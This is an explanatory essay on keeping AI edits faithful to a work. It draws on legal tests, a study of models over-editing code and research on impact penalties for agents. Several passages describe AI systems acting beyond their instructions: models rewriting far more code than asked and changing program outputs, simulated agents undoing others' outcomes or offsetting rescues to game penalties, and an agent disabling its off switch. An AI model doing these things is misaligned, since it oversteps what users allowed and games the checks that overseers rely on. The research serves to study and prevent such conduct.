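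Both decisions helped the inventors. Someone who discloses an idea but forgets to claim it doesn't have to prove they meant to claim it. *1412.01 Reissue Claims Must Be for Same General Invention* (2022), a section of the American patent office's manual, still refers to what the owner "objectively intended", though it tells examiners to look for this in the entire disclosure.

Intent still matters in deciding whether there was an error at all. The applicant in *Mead* lost because he had deliberately left the claims out of one application, planning to put them in another. In *Amos*, the inventors explained their attorney's oversight in a sworn declaration, and the board accepted it. Owners can therefore use their own account to show that an omission was a mistake, but not that the patent disclosed what they omitted.

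AI editing needs the same distinction. An author's notes may prove that a recommendation was left out of a report by accident, which is a good reason to add it now. But if someone asks a model what last week's version recommended, the model should leave that recommendation out of its answer.

### A stricter test after grant

The Federal Circuit has since made the document-based test stricter. In *Antares Pharma Inc. v. Medac Pharma Inc.* (2014), the original patent was for a jet injector, which pierces the skin with a needle and then forces the drug out. Antares obtained a reissue whose claims also covered other kinds of injection device with combinations of safety features, such as a latch, push button and needle guard. The Federal Circuit held the disputed claims invalid because the original patent did not "clearly and unequivocally disclose the newly claimed invention as a separate invention".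 The judges counted 48 uses of "jet" in seven pages, and the patent mentioned a push button only in one passage about jet injectors.

The computer in *Amos* also appeared in only one passage, but that passage described the alternative the inventors later claimed. Antares took features from a description of one device and claimed them without that device, in combinations the patent had never set out.

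The opinion in *Antares* also contains a small example of how shortening an accurate quotation can change its meaning. To show that a mere hint isn't enough, the judges wrote that Lefort's patent had hinted that water might be optional, and quoted its statement that water "can be admitted" to the reaction vessel. The full sentence continues "either in the liquid state, or as steam". In context, the choice seems to be between two forms of water, and the Supreme Court had found no passage that treated the water as optional.

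The patent in *In re Float'N'Grill LLC* (2023) was for a float that lets people grill food while standing in a lake or pool. The only fastening it described was a set of magnets. The owner applied for reissue claims to any removable fastening, arguing that readers would see that the type of fastening was unimportant. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the magnets were the only means described for a necessary task and the patent never presented them as optional or as just one example. The court did not think it mattered that an engineer could easily have used something else.

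The judges contrasted the grill case with *In re Peters*, a 1983 case about a display screen. The patent owner in that case could drop the tapered shape of some metal tips because the patent described no function for the taper. The grill result also differs from the result for Abbott's glucose sensor, because Abbott's application described several kinds of seal.

Before the patent was granted, the owner could have filed a further application claiming anything the original description adequately supported. The Federal Circuit treats the original patent requirement as an additional limit on owners who wait until after the grant, when the public can rely on the patent.

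The equivalent test for an AI edit is whether someone who reads only the original would recognise the claim as one the author was making. A loyalty card that a model might add to the shop owner's draft fails this test, however likely it is that the owner had one in mind. So do true corrections that the author would welcome.

### Correcting a contract to match the agreement

Contract law gives actual intention a much larger role. If a written contract fails to record what the parties intended, an English court can correct it to have the intended effect, a remedy called *rectification*. In *Joscelyne v Nissen* (1970), a father handed his car-hire business to his daughter, who shared his house. They had agreed that she would pay household bills such as gas, electricity and coal, but the contract they signed didn't cover those bills. The Court of Appeal allowed rectification, even though they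 had made no binding contract before the written one.

The same court explained the requirements in *FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust* (2019). A company had meant to supply a missing piece of security for a loan, but the documents it signed also imposed onerous extra obligations that neither side had intended. The court upheld rectification and held that, where there was no earlier binding contract, both parties must actually have had the same intention when they signed. They must also have shown it to each other, so that each understood the other to share it. The court declined to follow an earlier suggestion from the House of Lords that the test was how a reasonable observer would have understood their dealings.

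Judges will consider what two companies had in mind when they made a contract, but not what an inventor had in mind. One reason is that the evidence is better for contracts, since the parties usually leave emails and drafts from before the dispute and each can contradict the other. Courts also require convincing proof. The other reason is that a contract mainly binds the people who made it, and courts will generally not rectify it at the expense of an outsider who has bought rights under it in good faith.

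Most drafts that people give to AI models have one author, so a will is a closer comparison. English courts can rectify a will that fails to carry out the intentions of the person who made it because of a clerical error or because the drafter misunderstood the instructions. In *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), a husband and wife had each signed the will prepared for the other. The wife died first, and nobody noticed the mistake until after the husband's death. The UK Supreme Court treated it as a clerical error and rectified his will.

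The equivalent test for an AI edit is whether the author had already expressed a specific intention that the draft mistakenly fails to record. Suppose the engineer who typed 2031 had emailed the model and a colleague that morning, "We've settled on 2030 for the bearings." The patent rule still wouldn't permit a correction, but a court rectifying a document would treat the email as strong evidence of what the engineer intended.

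However, the engineer may have changed the date after sending the email. Courts hear from both sides before they decide, while a model may have only one old message and no reply. The model can ask the engineer, or mark the correction and name the email it relied on. Intention is the right standard when the goal is to produce what the author wants, but the model needs evidence of that intention beyond its own guess about what people usually mean.

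### Whether people could see the change coming

American government agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before they adopt it. The final version may differ, since comments would be pointless otherwise, but courts generally require it to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal.

In *Long Island Care At Home, Ltd. v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court applied this idea to a rule about care workers. According to SCOTUSblog, Evelyn Coke had worked for a home care company for more than twenty years without overtime pay. The law exempted people who provide "companionship services" from minimum wage and overtime rules. In 1974, the Labor Department proposed that the exemption not cover workers at certain large agencies, who already had wage protection. It then withdrew the proposal and exempted all companionship workers employed by agencies.

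Coke argued that the department had given inadequate notice, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The requirement is meant to ensure fair notice, and people can tell from a proposal that the agency is considering a subject and may adopt or drop what it proposed. The outcome was therefore "reasonably foreseeable".

For the workers of those large agencies, the final rule was the opposite of the proposal, so a revision can be foreseeable and still reverse the original. The limits on such reversals are disputed. In *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005), a federal appeals court had rejected a final rule that adopted the opposite of the interpretation the agency had proposed. A later petition, described in SCOTUSblog's *Empire Health Foundation v. Becerra* (2021), raised the question of whether either policy is always a logical outgrowth of a proposal that offers a choice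 between two. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the question open.

One possible test of an AI edit is whether the person who requested it could have foreseen the change from the instruction and any plan the model gave. A student who asks for help with grammar has no reason to expect a new conclusion, but one who asks, "Should I come down for or against self-driving cars? Pick one and revise the ending," should expect an ending that takes either side.

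A fair notice test catches unwelcome changes that a check of meaning would miss. If someone asks a model to shorten the introduction and it also converts the whole report to American spelling, every claim stays the same, but the author had no warning of the spelling change. The test is weaker against bad habits that authors have come to expect. Once they learn that models tend to delete "perhaps", they can foresee the deletion, but it is no more faithful than before.

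Notice also helps only if people can respond to it. The public can comment on a rule before it takes effect, and a model can give an author the same opportunity by listing its proposed substantive changes before making them. A list provided with the finished text is less useful, particularly if the author has to untangle fifty edits to reject one.

### Whether the new claim concerns the same events

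People who sue have to meet deadlines, but they often learn more as the case goes on. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 15(c), a claim added late *relates back*, meaning it counts as if it had been in the original document, if it "arose out of the conduct, transaction, or occurrence" set out there.

The leading case on how broadly to read those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mayle v. Felix* (2005). Jacoby Felix, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had one year to challenge his conviction in federal court. In his original petition, filed on time, he objected to the prosecution's use of a witness's videotaped statement. More than five months after the deadline, he added a claim that the police had coerced his own statements in a separate interrogation. He argued that both claims arose from the same event, his trial.

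The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this 7–2, because the new claim rested on facts that differed "in both time and type" from the original ones. If the trial counted as the event, almost any later objection to a conviction would relate back, and the deadline would have little effect. The Court agreed with a lower court that this approach defined an occurrence at "too high a level of generality".

The added claim may still be quite new, provided that the two share a "common core of operative facts". The opinion discusses several ordinary lawsuits:

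| Original complaint | Later addition | Does it relate back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence by a railway caused a worker's death | The locomotive lacked a required rear light | Yes |
| A company slandered the plaintiff to his or her employer | The same statements interfered with the plaintiff's employment | Yes |
| An employer retaliated over objections to how it collected sales tax | It retaliated over a report of payroll and inventory irregularities | No |
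| An agency applied a regulation wrongly | It adopted the regulation wrongly | No |

The widow in the railway case relied on a fact and a law that her first complaint hadn't mentioned, so she would almost certainly have failed the European disclosure test. Relation back is less strict because the opponent mainly needs to know in time which events to investigate, and because injured people often can't identify the cause until they see the other side's evidence.

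An AI model that edits a letter of complaint can check whether a new point concerns the events the author already described. Suppose a customer writes that a washing machine flooded the kitchen on 3 March. Adding that the inlet hose had split stays within that event, but adding that the machine arrived a week late raises a second grievance. The split hose is still a new claim, and the customer may not know whether it is true. The rule helps decide whether an addition stays on the subject, but it does not prevent invented details about that subject.

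The warning about generality applies more widely, because anyone who describes a text broadly enough can make nearly every addition look like part of it. For example, a recommendation to continue testing self-driving cars seems to belong in a student's essay if the essay is described only as "about self-driving cars". But if the essay argues that the cars will be a hindrance, the recommendation is a new and partly contrary point.

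### How basic the change is

California's voters can amend the state constitution by collecting signatures for a proposal and approving it in an election. A *revision*, however, has to begin with a two-thirds vote of the legislature or with a constitutional convention, so that a deliberative body considers the change before the public votes.

The constitution doesn't define the difference, and the state's Supreme Court considers both the quantity and the quality of the change. In *McFadden v. Jordan* (1948), the court kept a proposal off the ballot because of the quantity of change, since it would have repealed or substantially altered at least 15 of the constitution's 25 articles.

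In *Raven v. Deukmejian* (1990), the California court held that a change to the state constitution was a revision because of its qualitative effect. Voters had approved a package of criminal justice measures, including a clause that barred state courts from reading a list of defendants' rights in the state constitution as giving more protection than the federal constitution. The change was quantitatively small, since it affected a single article and deleted no existing words. But it would have transferred the power to decide what those state rights meant from California's courts to the US Supreme Court. The court struck down the clause and left the rest of the package in force.

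An AI model can make the same sort of change with one sentence. Suppose a company asks a model to tidy its expenses policy, and the model adds, "Where this policy conflicts with the group handbook, the handbook applies." The existing rules keep their wording, but head office can now override any of them by editing the handbook.

*Strauss v. Horton* (2009) shows the limit of this approach. Proposition 8 added fourteen words to the constitution: "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California." Its opponents argued that taking a fundamental right from a minority changed the constitution's basic principles and undermined the courts' role in protecting equality. The court upheld the measure as an amendment, six to one. The majority reasoned that same-sex couples lost the designation of marriage but kept the other legal protections of family relationships, and that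 the framework of government stayed the same. Justice Moreno dissented, arguing that a guarantee of equality is basic to the constitution and that denying equal rights to one minority fundamentally alters it. Voters repealed the provision in 2024.

As the dissent points out, the main weakness of a structural test is that a change can leave the framework intact and still be the most important one in the document for the people it affects. If a model changes "All staff may work from home on Fridays" to "All office staff may work from home on Fridays", the policy is organised the same way, but the warehouse planners can no longer work from home that day.

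An AI edit is structural if it changes something that much of the rest of the work depends on, such as the main conclusion, a definition or a rule about who decides. The model should get the principal's agreement before making such an edit, even if it is a single sentence. For example, it should have asked the student before reversing the comparison in the essay. Deleting "perhaps" from the same essay would probably pass as a mere amendment, so a structural test can't replace a check of individual commitments.

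## Limits on the size of an edit

A simple way to protect a work is to limit how much of it an AI model may change. A computer can measure the size of an edit exactly, whereas the legal tests all depend on someone judging what a document means. Software researchers can study such limits especially well because they can create tasks for which they already know how small a correct edit could be.

### Counting the changes

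*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For editing, it makes more sense to count changes to *tokens* than to letters. Tokens here are the words of a sentence or the names, keywords and symbols of a program.

Suppose an editor changes "costs rose sharply" to "costs fell". A computer finds the distance by filling in a grid. Each cell gives the distance between the original up to that row and the revision up to that column:

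| | (nothing) | costs | fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| costs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rose | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sharply | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the words for a cell's row and column match, the computer copies the number from the cell diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it adds 1 to the smallest of that number, the number above and the number to the left. The bottom right cell holds the distance, which is 2 because the editor replaced "rose" with "fell" and deleted "sharply". Dividing by the length of the longer text, three words, gives a normalised distance of 0.67.

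A large distance isn't a fault in itself, since some requests need large edits. *Over-editing* means changing more of a work than the instruction requires, so measuring it requires an estimate of how much change was necessary. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan subtract the necessary part:

excess distance = d(model's repair, faulty program) − d(minimal repair, faulty program)

Here *d* is the normalised distance. If a bug in a 100-token function needs one substitution, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces 20 tokens, including the faulty one, its edit has a distance of 0.20 and an excess of 0.19. Additions raise the distance less than substitutions do, because the distance is divided by the length of the longer text, which additions increase. Adding 100 tokens doubles the length of the function but scores only about 0.5.

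### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

Zhu, Lim and Kan knew the minimal repair for each function because they had introduced the bugs themselves. They took 400 working Python functions from a public benchmark and added one or two small errors to each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They kept a faulty function only if it failed its tests. The functions were about ten lines long. Half the repairs required changing a single token, and none changed more than two lines.

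One function had a boundary that was off by one, and correcting a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Other models given the same function typically inserted 2 to 60 lines, and the newest ones didn't always make the smallest edits.

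Across all 400 functions, models that repaired bugs about equally often could differ greatly in how much else they changed. These are the results without extended reasoning, first with a plain request and then with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible:

| Model | Passed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Passed, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
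| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

Newer models have replaced these. The plain request, "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function," may also have encouraged some of the extra code, because a model told to complete a function could reasonably treat it as unfinished. Someone who asks only for a bug fix might get smaller edits.

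The researchers also had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 working repairs from five models that had the highest excess. It labelled 64% as adding broad checks or fallbacks, 63% as solving the task afresh where a local correction would have worked and, more worryingly, 35% as changing the program's outputs or side effects. In one case, the original program wrote each measurement as a separate record on its own line, and the model's version wrote them all as a single list. The tests still passed, but a program that reads the file line by line could fail. Changing outputs or side effects is probably the closest equivalent in code to changing a commitment, although AI labellers agreed least on this category.

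### Do people see large edits as less faithful?

To check their measure, Zhu, Lim and Kan asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of repairs. Both repairs in each pair passed the tests, and the developers didn't know which models had written the repairs or how the repairs had scored. When a majority judged one repair more faithful to the original, that repair had the lower excess distance 96.9% of the time. The figure was 94.8% for repairs that a majority judged easier to review.

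The agreement is strong, but the question made it likely. The developers judged which patch better preserved "the original implementation", meaning the code as its author wrote it, and a patch that rewrites more of that code preserves less of it. They weren't asked whether the program still did what its author wanted. The result shows that the measure tracks something developers notice and care about, but it's much weaker evidence that small edits preserve meaning.

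A large excess wasn't always a fault either. One annotator examined 100 working repairs with high scores and found unnecessary changes in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

The study also excluded new features and large reorganisations, where the programmer may want a broad rewrite. Most requests about prose have the same problem, because a request like "make this more persuasive" has no identifiable minimal edit. Proofreading is an exception, because researchers could plant spelling mistakes in a clean essay and measure how much a model changes besides correcting them. This would be a useful test of the grammar edits that altered students' arguments.

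### Asking for a smaller edit

The instruction to preserve the original was only a few words at the end of the request. It cut the average excess distance across 50 combinations of model and settings from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50. The share of functions repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%. The models that had over-edited the most often showed the largest improvements, but GPT-5.5 with the instruction still changed about twice as much unnecessary code as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it.

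The wording of the instruction made a difference. For one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, Zhu, Lim and Kan compared several versions:

| Request | Repairs that passed | Excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix and complete the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Also keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
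| Stay within a budget of three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The fixed budget produced the smallest edits but slightly fewer successful repairs than the other instructions. It was unusually safe in this study because no function needed more than two changed lines. A user with a real bug rarely knows how many lines the repair will take, so "make the smallest possible patch" is probably the better request.

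Giving models more time to reason had mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared. With the preservation instruction, it helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 edit more. Larger models weren't reliably better either. In a family of Qwen coding models, the larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

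### Training models to make smaller edits

Users shouldn't have to remember a special instruction, so Zhu, Lim and Kan also tried to train the habit into a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. They compared four methods and tested the results on both the kinds of bug used in training and 20 new kinds:

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score (32.6% before training) |
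| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the minimal repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Learning to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate minimal repairs apparently learned to reverse particular kinds of error. It did very well on those but repaired fewer than half of the errors of new kinds, and it lost much of its general coding ability. Its excess on new bugs is slightly negative because some of its repairs were smaller than the supposed minimum.

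In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries many repairs and receives a score for each. A repair scored −0.2 if it failed the tests and 0.1 minus its excess distance if it passed. This method worked best overall, and the improvement also carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where the excess distance fell from 0.114 to 0.060. But the small model could repair only about 7% of those bugs, with or without the training.

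Under this scoring rule, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than one that doesn't work. Most programmers would rather have the working repair, even if it's bulky, so the rule makes sense for shaping a model's habits but not for measuring the quality of a repair. Anyone who adds a size penalty has to decide how much success to give up for smaller edits.

For prose, researchers have tried training models on the reasons for edits. In *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, Liu and Litman first train a model to recognise why a human writer made a revision, using labels such as "clarity" and "fluency". They identify the layers that matter most for that task, then train mainly those layers to revise a text according to a given label. The method did better than several other efficient training methods on small collections of revisions.

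Training on labeled edits might help a model keep a fluency edit from changing the argument. But it can only teach distinctions that the labels capture, and human annotators often disagreed about them. The "meaning-changed" label causes a further problem. When a researcher updates an accuracy figure from 78% to 83%, the new number comes from a new result. A model that sees only the old sentence and the label can't know the new figure, so training it to reproduce such edits may teach it to make facts up. Leaving these examples out, or including the new information in the request, would be safer.

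### Limits that software can enforce

A model may not follow its instructions or training, but the program around it can make some changes impossible. For example, the program can require the model to return a list of changes instead of a new text. Each item gives a passage from the original and its replacement, and ordinary software makes the substitutions. For the sentence about bridge bearings, the list would have one entry, replacing "need" with "needs". Any text not listed for replacement stays exactly as the author wrote it, because the model never retypes it.

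The software has to check that each quoted passage occurs exactly once, or it may change the wrong sentence. A model can also list a whole page as one change, which leaves it free to rewrite the page. Even a short list can contain a serious alteration, as the comma cases show. A change list limits where a model can alter the text and gives the author a record of every alteration, but someone still has to read the entries.

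Authors can also lock passages. A company might lock the definitions in a contract, or a journalist might lock direct quotations, and the software would reject any edit to them. Locking is a good way to protect exact wording, but it doesn't fully protect meaning. If "We give refunds in the following cases" is locked and the list below it isn't, a model can still change who gets a refund.

*Tracked changes* show each insertion and deletion and let the author accept or reject it. They are the most flexible of these methods, since the author can allow large improvements and refuse a one-word mistake, but the author has to check each change carefully. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions may teach them to confirm everything automatically. Similarly, an author who has just accepted forty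 added commas may well accept the deletion of "perhaps" without considering it.

Approving changes separately can also produce a text that the model did not propose and the author did not want. Suppose a model moves "in adults" from one sentence to the next, and the software shows this as a deletion and an insertion. If the author accepts the deletion and rejects the insertion, the condition disappears. Software should group changes that depend on each other. It could also let the author accept all spelling corrections at once, but request separate approval for changes to numbers, negatives, conditions and words such as "usually".

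### What developers tell their models

OpenAI tells its models to change only what they were asked to change when they transform a text, for example by translating, reformatting or annotating it. Users and developers can override this default.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a short function that is supposed to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts with 0 as the smallest value so far and replaces it whenever it finds a smaller one, so it wrongly returns 0 if every number in the list is positive. A developer asks the model to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds, and to return only the code. OpenAI wants the model to add the labels and leave the bug in place, because even a correct fix would break the rule.

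The approved answer also changes the starting value from 0 to 0.0 to match its new label as a decimal number. The user didn't mention that value, but the requested labels wouldn't fit properly without the change. The rule therefore has to allow changes to things the user didn't name when the request makes them necessary.

If a person makes the same request in a chat, OpenAI wants the same edit plus a warning about the bug and a suggested fix. This is the better outcome because the programmer learns about the problem and decides what to do. When another program will use the output directly, the model should follow the instruction without comment, since an unexpected remark could break that program. Nobody then hears about the bug, but developers could avoid this by giving the model a separate place to record warnings.

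For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must check with the user. The model has to stay within that scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and it should ask for approval if a wider scope would help. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to these rules.

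Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Its advice to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally sets no limit on how many words a model may change. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic acknowledged that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but argued that models can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. OpenAI's rule for transforming text is easier to check, because a tester can compare the two versions and judge which changes the request required. Anthropic's approach suits requests such as "improve the flow", where the user clearly welcomes some changes they haven't specified.

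The two companies' positions are close in practice. OpenAI also tells its models to consider the purpose behind an instruction, and Anthropic also wants Claude to point out additional bugs without necessarily fixing them. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec.

A model that acts on what it thinks the user wants will often guess wrong. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models could predict the next change a user would ask for, using 1,136 real conversations in which ChatGPT had produced something such as code or a document. The best model, gpt-6.1-sol, matched the actual request with its first guess 28% of the time and with one of five guesses 47% of the time. When the request depended on information the user hadn't yet mentioned, one of five guesses matched only 18% of the time. In one conversation, the user wanted an email about a training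 session to say that it could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which the model had no way of knowing.

The user might have liked the other suggestions too, so a wrong prediction isn't necessarily an unwelcome edit. Still, these results favour suggesting extra changes rather than making them silently, as OpenAI recommends for the bug in the chat.

### Small edits with large effects

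The main objection to all limits on size is that the size of an edit says little about its effect on meaning. Take the sentence "The drug may help most patients", and count each word as one token:

| Revision | Edits | Normalised distance | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The drug will help most patients" | 1 | 0.17 | Turns a possibility into a prediction |
| "Most patients may benefit from the drug" | 6 | 0.86 | Almost none |

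A limit of 0.5 would allow the first revision and reject the second. Edit distance also has no operation for moving text. If an author asks a model to move a 100-word paragraph to the end of a long report, the distance can be close to 200 (100 deletions and 100 insertions), even though the wording hasn't changed.

A strict limit can even change a text's meaning. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to replace all 60 uses of "client" in a contract with "customer", but the software allows only 50 changes. The contract would then use both words, and a reader might reasonably think that clients and customers were different groups with different rights.

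Defenders of small edits can reply that people are more likely to catch a mistake in a small edit. If a model changes only "may" to "will", the author has only one tracked word to check. The developers' preference for smaller patches supports this reply, as does Kaliutau's finding that AI judges were more likely to approve a change of meaning when the rest of the passage was also reworded.

This is a good reason to prefer small edits, as long as somebody reviews them. Keeping edits small gives no protection when an author clicks "accept all" or when an agent edits a file that nobody reads, so an edit with a low distance still needs a check of its meaning. A high distance is more useful as a warning, if the reviewer considers what the author asked for. When an author asks for a grammar check on a paragraph with two mistakes and 40% of the words come back different, the model has almost certainly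 done more than correct the grammar, and the author should compare the two versions before using the new one.

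## Penalties on an agent's impact

Edit distance measures how much of a work changed, but not what effect the change has. Between 2015 and 2021, several alignment researchers tried to measure the effects of an agent's actions directly and lower its score for causing too many. They worked mostly with theory and small simulated worlds, but anyone who wants to penalise unwanted edits will face the same design choices.

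### A goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the worry that a harmless goal can become dangerous when a powerful AI pursues it. An AI told to filter someone's spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they give it this objective:

U = u − μR

Here *U* is the total the AI tries to maximise, and *u* measures its success at the task. *R* measures how different the world is because of the AI, and μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how many points each unit of *R* subtracts from *U*.

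The task score *u* needs an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. Suppose *u* is the number of paperclips the AI makes, μ is 1, and taking over the steel industry has an *R* of 1,000. If the takeover produces a million extra paperclips, the gain far outweighs the penalty. But if *u* is capped at 1, which the AI reaches by making a hundred paperclips, the takeover would bring the same penalty without raising *u*.

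Armstrong and Levinstein say that *R* has no upper limit, but one of their main proposals for measuring it does. They imagine describing the world by billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values, *V*:

R = max | P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off) |

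Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so μ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh *u*. The formula can also fail to detect that the AI has completely transformed the world. Suppose the world could turn out in a million equally likely ways without the AI, and the AI replaced these with a million different ones, also equally likely. No combination's probability would change by more than one in a million. Adding up all the differences would reveal the change.

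They use probabilities because almost any action has large effects eventually. In their example, an AI serves breakfast to an unpredictable voter, who then swings a very close election. They don't want to count serving the breakfast as high impact, because so many other trivial events could have swung the result.

### What to compare the result with

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices in designing a penalty. The designer chooses a *baseline*, the state to compare the result with, and a *deviation measure*, which turns the difference into a number.

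The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*. An AI model would interfere in a similar way if it undid a colleague's edits to a shared document to keep the text as it was.

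The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. The agent can do best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back to break, which is called *offsetting*.

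*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to stop an agent from undoing its own work to lower its penalty. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by putting the vase back in danger.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both.

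### Counting lost possibilities

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back at all, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) × sum over all states s of max( reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0 )

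*N* is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a room contains a vase, which is whole or broken, and a door, which is open or closed. That gives four states. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays whole and the door stays closed, and all four states remain reachable:

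| State | Reachable after breaking the vase? | Reachable after opening the door? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vase whole, door closed | No | Yes |
| Vase whole, door open | No | Yes |
| Vase broken, door closed | Yes | Yes |
| Vase broken, door open | Yes | Yes |
| **Penalty** | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0/4 = 0 |

Opening the door carries no penalty because the agent can close it again. A *discounted* version of the penalty also accounts for delay by multiplying a state's reachability by a number such as 0.99 for each step needed to reach it. The penalty is then about 0.005 for opening the door, because closing it takes a step, and 0.4975 for breaking the vase.

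Krakovna and colleagues work through a similar case with two vases, where the penalty for breaking one is also 0.5 without discounting. Extending their calculation shows a weakness. The penalty for breaking both vases is 0.75, and each further vase broken in a larger collection adds half as much as the one before. An agent that has broken one of a hundred vases would receive less than 0.5 in further penalty for breaking the other 99.

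The weight μ determines what the agent does with these penalties. Suppose one agent earns 1 point for crossing the room by the shortest path, which breaks the vase, or 0.9 for a slower route through the door. Another earns 1 point for fetching a key sealed inside the vase, which it can't do without breaking it. If each pays the undiscounted penalty once, their scores are:

| μ | Crossing: break the vase | Crossing: use the door | Key: break the vase | Key: do nothing |
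| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | **0.95** | 0.90 | **0.95** | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | **0.90** | **0.50** | 0 |
| 3 | −0.50 | **0.90** | −0.50 | **0** |

If the key is worth breaking a vase for, μ should be between 0.2 and 2. The first agent breaks the vase to save a little time if μ is lower, and the second never fetches the key if μ is higher.

A designer could start with a high μ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe, because the range of useful values can be tiny. In the example, a designer who started at 10 and lowered μ in steps of 5 would go from 5, where the second agent does nothing, to 0, where the first breaks the vase needlessly. There may even be no useful range. If news of anything a powerful AI did would spread and affect economic policy or later AI research, the AI might have to choose between doing nothing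 and having a large impact.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner and colleagues measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each auxiliary goal *i*, Qᵢ(a) is the best total reward the agent could expect on that goal after taking action *a*. The penalty adds up the changes:

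penalty(a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing) |

score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / sum over i of Qᵢ(nothing)

The weight λ has the same role as μ, and the division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. For example, suppose the agent could earn 10 points on one auxiliary goal and 5 on another after doing nothing, but 4 and 7 after taking an action. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, or 0.53 after dividing by 10 + 5 = 15.

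The change still counts towards the penalty, even though it made the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to cover cases such as an agent disabling its off switch. That agent can pursue almost any goal better than one that people have shut down, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one of their simulated worlds, five were enough to prevent the side effect. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to achieve some goals tends to stay able to achieve others.

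They then compared versions of the method in five small grid worlds, each with a different side effect to avoid:

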